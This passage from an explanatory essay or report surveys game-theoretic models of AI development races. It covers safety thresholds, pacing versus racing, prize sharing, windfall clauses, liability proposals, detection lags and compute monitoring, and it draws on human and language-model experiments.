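For similar reasons, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race. It would raise both players' estimates of D, but D cancels out. The accident could help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, which Tan's proposed remedies, liability and prize sharing, would do directly.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying at once if the player does not. In Tan's model, more time for safety research makes the system safer, so the players could reduce the danger if both waited, but a player who waits alone gets no such benefit. Tan assumes the rival will rush and contrasts this with the RAND model, in which the players decide beforehand whether to race.

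### How firms might stop at a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each choose how fast their capability grows, from zero to a fixed maximum speed. The firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a constant fraction g of the maximum speed.

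Neither firm risks a disaster while both stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a continuing risk of disaster, called the hazard, which may grow as that firm moves further past the threshold. The hazard lasts until the threshold catches up, even during a pause. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace, meaning they keep to the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh compare the two using the effective hazard, the constant level of risk at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the real, changing risk. Their main theorem divides the possibilities into three regions.

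| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, while lasting joint pacing is impossible |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, while always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Suppose racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20 per cent a year, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. The limits are then 10 and 20 per cent a year. Suppose also that the hazard is the same however far the firms are above the threshold, and that the firms discount the future by 25 per cent a year.

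At a hazard of 5 per cent a year, racing is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit, while pacing is worth only 6.7 times. The firms therefore race, despite a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. Both prefer this gamble to pacing, so mistrust does not explain the race. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

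At 15 per cent, racing is worth 5 and pacing is still worth 6.7. Both firms now prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. This middle region exists only because each firm's progress hurts its rival. If β were zero, the two limits would be the same and there would be no problem of trust.

Above 20 per cent, a firm that is ahead does better to slow down for a while, even if its rival never will. The hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a leader that stops at the threshold gives up its lead but removes the danger until the follower catches up.

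Just below the upper limit, the exchange is nearly worthwhile, and a leader can lose little by trying restraint and failing. In one example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race after all, ends up with only about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. But if the firms are already far above the threshold, they keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and expose them to too much danger in the meantime.

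Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, this threat works whenever each firm would rather pace forever than race forever. The shared danger thus makes the threat work, whereas it failed in the simple example, where patient players preferred a race to peace.

The threat also works because the rival survives to carry it out. In this model, a firm that gets ahead earns more, but it never eliminates its rival or escapes its competition. A chance of a decisive win would make a breach more tempting, just as a higher q raised the required c in the first example. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while.

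### Why patience helps here

In the models of war and price competition, patience made conflict more likely because fighting brought losses at first and gains later. Racing past a safety threshold can reverse that timing, with the extra profit beginning at once and the danger growing as the firms move further past the threshold.

Suppose the hazard for the same two firms starts at zero and rises by 2.5 percentage points with each year of racing. Firms that discount the future by 50 per cent a year value racing at 2.8 times their current annual profit and pacing at 2.5 times, so they race. Firms that discount it by 25 per cent value racing at 6.3 times and pacing at 6.7, so pacing becomes possible. If the hazard did not grow, patience would make no difference to the limits.

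Fear of disaster may make people less patient. Tan cites a 2025 paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who argue that when people recognise a greater risk of extinction, they discount the future more heavily and so invest less in preventing extinction. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that impatience would make racing more likely.

Faster safety work also favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by keeping to a threshold that rises quickly. With a constant hazard, raising the speed of safety from half to three quarters of the maximum would halve the limits, to 5 and 10 per cent a year. But if the hazard instead rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

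### How much one side can achieve by holding back

These models differ mainly on whether one side's restraint lowers the chance of disaster and whether the rival will respond to it. Roussel and colleagues' model helps measure the first. In it, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing, which here means taking every precaution. Pausing slows a state down but does not rule out winning. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

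Let the value of winning safely be 1. If the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and the more capable state usually wins, their formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe would cost less than about 1.6, both states race.

- If it would cost between 1.6 and 8.9, both may pause or both may race, depending on what each expects.

- If it would cost more than 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

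The second limit is high because a state that pauses alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly. It has an 18 per cent chance of beating a rival that races, so its pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 12.3 per cent. If the pause did not lower that chance at all, no catastrophe would be bad enough to justify pausing alone, which is Tan's result.

Both limits fall, to about 0.8 and 2.2, if the outcome of the race depends more on luck, because a sprint then gives a state less of an advantage. They also fall if defeat is less harmful.

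Unequal states can reach a fourth outcome, in which the stronger one pauses and the weaker one races. Suppose the stronger state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. This outcome then occurs when the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The stronger state will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to take risks, while the weaker state needs the extra speed to have much chance.

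| Model | Does one side's restraint lower the danger? | Can the rival respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | No, unless one side's system is safer | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Slightly, if the states are level | No, both choose once |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, if that side is ahead | Yes, at once |

Even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is level with its rival cannot lower the danger by slowing down unless its rival responds by slowing down too. The leading AI companies are so close together that one of them pausing alone would probably give the world no more than a few extra months, so its rivals' response would matter more than the delay itself.

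Tan's assumption that the rival cannot be influenced is most plausible at the very end of a race, when both sides have a system ready to deploy, and less plausible during the years of development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and think cooperation or deterrence can change what the opponent does.

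Rivals also have to agree roughly on how bad the danger is. In the first example, a side that puts c at 60 per cent would hold back, but one that puts it at 20 per cent would race. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing. They point to an open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, and to the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed later that year at Bletchley Park in England. These are signs of worry, but they do not show that any government thinks it would lose more in a catastrophe than it could gain by winning.

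### An AI race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online as rival technology companies to test how people respond to danger in a race. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

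Unsafe development also earned more in every round. Each player earned 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner who had been unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the treatment.

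In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize with a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. If both are always unsafe, each can expect about 7. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two players who are always unsafe can expect about 61 each, slightly more than two who are always safe.

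Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found no difference. From the second round onwards, players chose unsafe development 55.8 per cent of the time at 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent of the time at 90. The players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

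The researchers added the 10 per cent treatment later. Players in it were unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time, and the difference from the other two treatments was only just statistically significant. That difference disappeared in the main regressions, which covered 338 participants and controlled for age, sex, nationality and risk attitudes.

The rival's last move was the clearest predictor of what a player did next. The odds that a player would be unsafe more than doubled if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. This pattern looks like reciprocity, but the players may have been trying to keep up rather than to punish. The analysis was exploratory (not planned in advance) and cannot prove that one move caused the next.

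Despite the paper's title, the evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. But this result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for the player's first move. After a round in which the player had been unsafe and the rival safe, being behind did not have that effect.

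A setback in this game hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment did not test a shared disaster. A private risk should deter players more than a shared one, because they can avoid it by playing safe themselves and Tan's cancellation does not apply. It is therefore surprising that raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no difference. But people might take more care when a mistake would ruin somebody else, or when much more than £2 was at stake.

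### The same race between language models

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices at each maximum risk, for people and for five of the seven models they compared. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
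|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 60% | 55.8 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 49.6 | 15.1 |
| 90% | 56.4 | 69.9 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 56.7 | 14.5 |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the two GPT models showed no steady response. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, choosing the unsafe option almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but it played quite differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, yet it barely predicted the model's choices.

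A model's restraint in this game may reflect confusion rather than caution. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the race. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but it correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. They did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison.

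The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Pham and colleagues described the head of each company at one of six levels of willingness to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

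## Sharing the prize, merging the rivals and charging for damage

Rivals often keep racing despite a shared danger because winning is still worth far more than losing. Companies and governments could try to change those payoffs by making the winner give up part of the prize, combining the rivals into one project, or charging whoever causes damage.

### How much the winner has to give up

Suppose the winner of a decisive victory must give up a share s of its payoff v. The condition for restraint becomes

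R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[q(1 − s)v + (1 − q)w].

In the construction firms example, a breach has a one-in-four chance of winning outright (q = 0.25). At v = 10, R = 3 and w = 1, the firms cannot sustain restraint at any discount factor without sharing the prize. For very patient firms, the condition reduces to 3 ≥ 2.5(1 − s) + 0.75, so giving up 10 per cent of the prize is enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, the immediate gain from a breach still matters, so the share has to be about 19 per cent.

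With that share, the loser would get 1.9 per period instead of nothing, which is more than the 1 it would earn from mutual breach. That weakens the other motive for breaching, the fear of being ruined by a rival who moves first.

These modest shares are enough only because a failed breach leads to a stalemate worth 1. If the fight that follows always produces a winner, two evenly matched rivals each have an even chance of receiving (1 − s)v or sv. The average is v/2, whatever the value of s. With v = 10 that is 5, which is more than the 3 from restraint, so sharing makes losing the race less bad but cannot make the race a punishment.

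The result changes if the money goes to outsiders. An even race is then worth 5(1 − s) to each side, where s is the share the winner must give away, and patient rivals prefer restraint once s is at least 40 per cent. If breaching also gives a side a one-in-four chance of winning before the race begins, that minimum rises to 52 per cent.

### Sharing a dangerous prize

Sharing with the loser is more useful when haste itself is dangerous. In Tan's model, where the shared loss from a disaster cancels out, let the player who deploys second receive a share S of the system's value V. The payoffs are then

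deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy: SπV − (1 − π)D.

As before, π is the chance of safety, D each player's loss in a disaster and I the cost of deployment. The payoffs are equal when V = I/[π(1 − 2S)], so a larger S makes players wait for a more valuable system. An overseer who counted both players' losses would wait until V reached [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. Setting the two thresholds equal gives the share that would make the players wait as long as the overseer:

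S* = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D].

With the earlier numbers (π = 0.8, D = 100 and I = 10), S* is 40 per cent, and the players wait until the system is worth 62.5 instead of 12.5. At that value both expect to break even, so neither deploys at an expected loss. If D is 1,000, S* rises to about 49 per cent.

S* is always less than half. At an equal split, the first to deploy bears the whole cost and gains no advantage, so each player would rather the other went first. Tan would still rather set the share too high than too low, because nobody can measure π or D accurately and a delay does much less harm than a catastrophe.

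The formula assumes two equally capable players who agree about the danger. If D = 100 and one player thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and the rival's only 70 per cent, even an equal split will not persuade that player to let the rival go first, however little the system is worth. Developers who distrust each other's safety work would also have to settle that disagreement.

### The windfall clause

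*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donating a significant part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, so the clause would shrink the prize for every contestant rather than compensate the loser.

*Democratising AI* (2023) places the clause between taxation and charity, since firms could choose whether to sign but would have to pay if they did. A signatory would have to donate only if its annual profits exceeded a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. Even 1 per cent of that output is more than $1 trillion, over twelve times Anthropic's yearly run rate in October 2026. The clause would therefore change little about today's commercial competition.

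That distant trigger makes the clause cheap to sign. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that firms commit little of their expected revenue if they think a windfall is unlikely. In its model of a race, firms that have all signed compete for a smaller prize. The model also includes a measure of how much a firm dislikes the causes its money would support, called "donation enmity". At a value of 0.4, a firm regards the donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Firms that expect to win enormous profits have the most to lose by signing, and their restraint matters most.

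After a decisive win, somebody has to make the winner pay the promised share. A court could probably force a very rich company to pay if it still needed banks, customers and its government's permission to operate. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the winner will pay, the construction firms with a discount factor of 0.9 must promise 38 per cent of the prize instead of 19. If the chance is below 19 per cent, even promising the entire prize is not enough.

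Tan describes the windfall clause as a treaty that redistributes the gains after one side wins, but also assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every domain. Under that assumption, the winner would have a decisive strategic advantage and could refuse to give the loser its share.

Rivals could instead share the technology before anyone wins. Euronews (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared human-level general AI (AGI) to a "ring of power" and proposed sharing it broadly, "for no one to have the ring". In the condition for restraint, sharing lowers q rather than v, because rivals with the same technology can still compete and retaliate. Sharing also gives more people access to any dangerous capabilities the technology has.

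### Turning rivals into partners

Firms that own a project together have no reason to race each other to finish it. In a research joint venture, they split the cost of the work and share the results. In a patent pool, they combine their existing patents and license them as a package. In the two-firm patent race described earlier, each firm spent 25 to compete for a prize of 100. A joint project could cut spending to 5 each, and neither firm could gain by secretly outspending the other unless it also ran a rival project.

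Evidence on whether joint ventures reduce duplicated effort is mixed. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied Sematech, a consortium that fourteen American chipmakers formed with government support in 1987. They estimated in 1996 that it cut members' combined research spending by about $300 million a year, as one would expect if sharing results saved them from repeating each other's work. But Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara found in 1998 that Japanese firms that often took part in research consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. Cheaper or more productive research can encourage firms to do more of it, so a joint venture may end a race between its members without slowing the technology.

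A patent pool may slow a technology's development. In 2010, Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser found that the pool American sewing machine makers ran from 1856 to 1877 appeared to discourage innovation, especially by its members. This hurt buyers of sewing machines, but a similar slowdown might benefit people if the technology endangered everyone.

The antitrust objection is that research partners can also agree to raise prices or hold back better products. Since 1984, American law has required courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically, but it does not give rivals general permission to restrict what they sell. Roll Call mentions a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, a much narrower activity than running a joint laboratory. A draft AI bill backed by Representative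 Lori Trahan would extend that law through fiscal 2035.

A firm may also prefer that its rivals merge without it. Suppose three firms compete for the prize of 100 under the same rules as before. Each spends about 22 and expects a profit of about 11. If two merge, total spending falls from 67 to 50, and the merged firm expects a profit of 25, or 12.5 for each partner. That is only slightly more than each expected before the merger, while the firm that stayed out now expects 25 for itself.

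Countries invited to join an international AI project would face a similar temptation and would worry about their position while it was being set up. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over dangerous atomic work, but intended to keep its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. A joint AI project could also gain a decisive advantage itself, so its members would have to make sure that no single government could seize the project. That would be difficult if most of the computers were in one country.

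### A promise to stop competing

A company can also promise to join a rival's project instead of racing it. OpenAI made this promise in its Charter, first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In the text recorded by the policy archive ETO AGORA, OpenAI was concerned that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

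A leader that trusted this promise could spend longer on safety, since its closest follower would soon become its partner. But the Charter did not specify who would judge whether a rival met the description, and left the details to case-by-case agreements. It also did not bind anyone else. Because leads are now so short, several companies might reach the trigger within weeks of each other, and each could argue that the others should assist it.

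The promise no longer appears in the principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026, according to Euronews. Willison describes a clause under which Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. That clause also appeared to end that month, on 27 April. Companies can drop or renegotiate promises about a distant prize as it comes closer, so those promises may not last until they are needed.

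### Making the developer pay

Liability requires whoever causes harm to pay for it. In Tan's model, it breaks the cancellation because only the player that deploys the system faces the charge. Let K be an extra charge on that player if the system proves unsafe, and suppose the winner takes the whole prize. Deploying first is now worth

πV − (1 − π)(D + K) − I,

while letting the rival deploy is still worth −(1 − π)D. The two are equal when V = [I + (1 − π)K]/π. This matches the overseer's threshold if K = 2D, which Tan calls the double liability rule. The charge has to cover both players' losses because the first player's own loss has cancelled out of its decision.

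In the numerical example, K is 200 and the player waits until the system is worth 62.5, as it did with a 40 per cent share. But it now deploys expecting to lose 20, because it would lose 20 anyway if its rival went first. Liability aligns the decision with the players' combined interests but does not remove the pressure to move first.

Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan acknowledges, and no court would be left to enforce payment. The rule is more practical for serious accidents that society survives. Even then, a developer can pay only what it has. If it owns assets of 50, setting liability at 200 has the same effect as setting it at 50, and the threshold rises only from 12.5 to 25. A partial charge can still work alongside prize sharing. With liability of 50 and a 30 per cent share for the second player, the threshold is again 62.5.

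Tan would collect the money before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond held by an independent party. A developer that released a system without a safety certificate would forfeit the deposit whether or not a disaster followed. Under the formula above, the developer pays only if the system is unsafe. A certain loss of 40 has the same expected cost as a 20 per cent chance of losing 200, so the deposit could be much smaller than the double liability rule suggests. But Tan concedes that a leader might willingly give up the deposit to avoid being dominated by its rival.

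The charge also has to apply to both players. If only one faces it, that player waits until the system is worth 62.5, while its rival still deploys at 12.5. An American law that did not cover Chinese developers could have this effect in a close race between the two countries.

### What American lawmakers propose

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think this approach would work better than new rules. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force warned developers to report such incidents immediately and repair the harm. The task force did not say what would happen to developers who failed to do so.

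Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak. Courts have few precedents for deciding how careful a developer must be, or how to divide the blame between the company that built a model and the customer who gave it instructions. Several proposals address these questions.

The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems like other products, according to a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Trahan's draft CLAIM Act. In November, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, released an outline of it (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model bill based on strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove that the developer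 was careless.

| Proposal | What developers would face |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Lawsuits by federal and state attorneys general and private parties over defective design, failure to warn and similar faults |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Easier lawsuits by third parties harmed by AI agents |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, civil penalties, and emergency orders to stop dangerous models |
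| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Strict liability for catastrophic harm, including class actions, with a ban on waivers and forced arbitration |

None of these was law in early December 2026. Some senators want to go further and hold both makers and users of advanced models criminally as well as civilly liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

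Lawsuits usually come after the damage, and a decisive win could come before a court rules. The power to stop a model in advance may therefore matter more than the size of any later award. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The median time at the top has recently been seven weeks, so the lead could change hands about eleven times in that period.

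### An authority stronger than the winner

A fine for breaching restraint has to outweigh a lasting advantage, so a one-off fine must be larger for more patient players. For the construction firms with a one-in-four chance of winning outright, a fine of 4.25 that is sure to be imposed is enough at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.99 the fine must be nearly 27. The share of the prize that the winner must give up falls from about 19 to 11 per cent between the same two discount factors, because the winner pays it in every period. But an authority that relies on a continuing payment must still be able to collect it long after the win.

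A government can do that with a company as long as it controls the territory where the company has its offices, staff and data centres. It may be less willing to do so if it thinks the company's victory will also be the country's. A government that fears losing to a foreign rival has a reason to waive fines, delay safety rules or take over the leading project itself.

Governments can sign a treaty to share the gains from AI, but no higher authority can enforce it. After a decisive win, the other signatories could enforce it only if they could still hurt the winner, for example with a secure second strike. But then the win was not fully decisive, and they could use the same threat to bargain for a share.

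## Detecting a breach while it can still be answered

After a decisive win, it is too late to fine or threaten the winner. But a breach usually takes time to succeed, and a rival who discovers it early enough can still respond. The detection lag is the time between a breach and the rival's discovery of it.

Suppose one construction firm breaches in secret, earns 5 per period, and has a 10 per cent chance each period of winning outright. Once its rival notices and retaliates, there is no further chance of a win and both firms earn 1 per period. As before, restraint is worth 3 per period and an outright win 10.

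| Periods before the rival notices | Chance of winning first | Average payoff per period afterwards | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 2.7 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 3.4 | none is enough |

If detection lags by two periods, the chance of winning stays below the earlier limit of 2/9 (about 0.22) for very patient firms, but a three-period lag raises it to 27 per cent, above the limit. If the rival checks every period, a firm that breaches has only a 10 per cent chance of winning before the rival retaliates.

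Detection is useful only if the response works. If the firm still had a 10 per cent chance of winning in every period after its rival noticed the breach, it would almost certainly win eventually.

### Taking small steps

Rivals can also limit how much one side gains from a breach before the other notices. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines two people who each promise a large gift to the Red Cross if the other gives too. Whoever gives first may be cheated. If they divide the gifts into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith without ever risking more than one payment.

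The same method could work for an agreement to switch off data centres. Suppose a side that secretly kept all its data centres running would have a 40 per cent chance of winning before the other could restart, far above the limit of 22 per cent. If both sides instead switch off a quarter at a time, and inspect each other before going further, cheating at any one stage might give only about a 10 per cent chance of winning.

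This assumes the advantage depends on the difference in computing power between the two sides. If it depends on the ratio, the last stages are the most dangerous, because a side with a few computers would face a rival with almost none. Those stages would have to be smaller, or the sides could agree to leave some computers running.

### How long a better model can stay hidden

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how long a detection lag firms can tolerate when they are pacing, or keeping their AI within a safety threshold. Each firm sees its rival's internal model only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag of L years. A firm that secretly races for those L years builds a lead of L times the difference between full speed and the agreed pace. Its rival can then race too, but cannot close the gap.

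In the earlier example with a constant 15 per cent annual risk of disaster from racing, pacing is worth 6.7 times a firm's annual profit. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, a secret breach is worth

10 − 5e^(−0.1L).

With no lag, that is 5, the same as in an open race. It reaches 6.7 at a lag of about four years, so pacing can survive any shorter lag. A lower risk of disaster makes a breach more attractive, so the longest tolerable lag falls to 17 months at a risk of 12 per cent, eight months at 11 and four months at 10.5. The firms cannot sustain pacing at any lag if the risk is below 10 per cent, but they can sustain it at every lag if the risk is above 20 per cent, because racing is then too dangerous even for a firm that nobody is watching. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection does not guarantee restraint.

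These figures are probably too generous. In the model, a hidden AI system earns nothing, endangers nobody and doesn't help its owner's research until the firm deploys it. A real company could use an unreleased system to build the next one. The model also leaves out the possibility that a firm could win outright, which would make a long lag much more dangerous.

### Why faster news can first hurt and then help

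*Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, examines how quickly firms learn that a rival has stopped. Two firms develop AI at full speed until each stops for good, and the risk of disaster ends only when both have stopped. News that one has stopped reaches the other after a random delay, so a firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped recently.

In the main example, with time measured in years, racing brings disaster after one year on average. If both firms stop at once, each gets 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, each gets 1.18 times that profit, and a firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74 times.

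When both firms are sure that the other is rational, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. If news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, so they may race past the point where they should have stopped, but this overrun shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in the news.

Doubt about the rival does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh call the probability that the rival is rational "trust", and they find three zones.

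- With low trust, both firms race until disaster strikes, in every equilibrium.

- With medium trust, rational firms may stop together at an agreed time, or may never stop. Neither is willing to stop first and hope that the other follows.

- With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems likely to hold out. Two rational firms might still race forever, but the chance of this falls with the square of the odds. If trust is twice the minimum for this zone, the chance is at most a quarter.

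How quickly news arrives changes the boundaries between the zones. The table shows what each plan is worth to a firm that sees only an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is rational. "Wait and check" means ignoring the agreed time and stopping only when there is proof that the rival has stopped.

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait and check | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
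| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

In this example, if news that a rival has stopped takes four years to arrive, waiting for proof is so dangerous that a firm does better to stop at the agreed time. If the news takes a year, waiting is better, so each firm waits for the other, neither stops, and disaster is certain. If it takes three months, a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon enough, which is better than racing forever. The agreement to stop together fails once the average delay falls below about 28 months, and early stopping becomes possible again below about seven.

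If the rival has less than about a 5 per cent chance of being rational, detection doesn't help, however fast it is. The example is extreme, since few people expect disaster within a year, but the same problem could affect a real agreement. Moderately good inspection could tempt each side to let the other go first.

Stopping in small stages might reduce that temptation, but firms in the model can only stop completely and permanently. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of resuming might support earlier stopping.

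### When knowing a rival's strength is dangerous

An older model gives a reason to keep rivals ignorant. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

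The teams also feel some enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to give the chance of disaster with two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
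| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. When capabilities are public, a leader that knows it is only just ahead cuts its precautions to stay there. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can choose complete safety. Teams that know nothing choose a level between these extremes. The last row shows that public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when the teams are less hostile.

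Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the slightest advantage guarantees victory in this model. In their model, luck also matters. Knowing a rival's capability still leads close competitors to cut corners, but competitors who are far apart learn that they can relax. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. As luck becomes more important, the calming effect on distant competitors outweighs the added corner-cutting by close ones.

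The models also differ in what rivals learn and how they can respond. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are, choose a safety level once, and cannot respond if another team cuts corners. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm sees its rival's deployed capability and can start racing in reply. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped and can stop too. Armstrong's result is therefore a reason to avoid publishing close rankings, but not a strong reason to avoid checking whether each side has kept a promise. Inspectors could report only that a developer is within an agreed limit, although a capability test may also reveal how strong the developer is.

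### What outsiders can check

Hardware is the easiest thing to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how many calculations developers can use to train a model. Inspectors would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips.

Suppose a large training run needs 10²⁶ calculations and each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A data centre with 100,000 chips could finish the run in about a month, while a hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years.

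Large data centres are hard to conceal. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that these centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. He expects the initial monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

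But counting chips does not reveal how well developers use them. If a new method made training ten times more efficient, the hidden site in the example would need less than ten months. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes this objection. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a capable model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold also notes that work on advanced AI is spread over many laboratories and sites, and that the AI-assisted inspection tools some proposals rely on do not yet exist.

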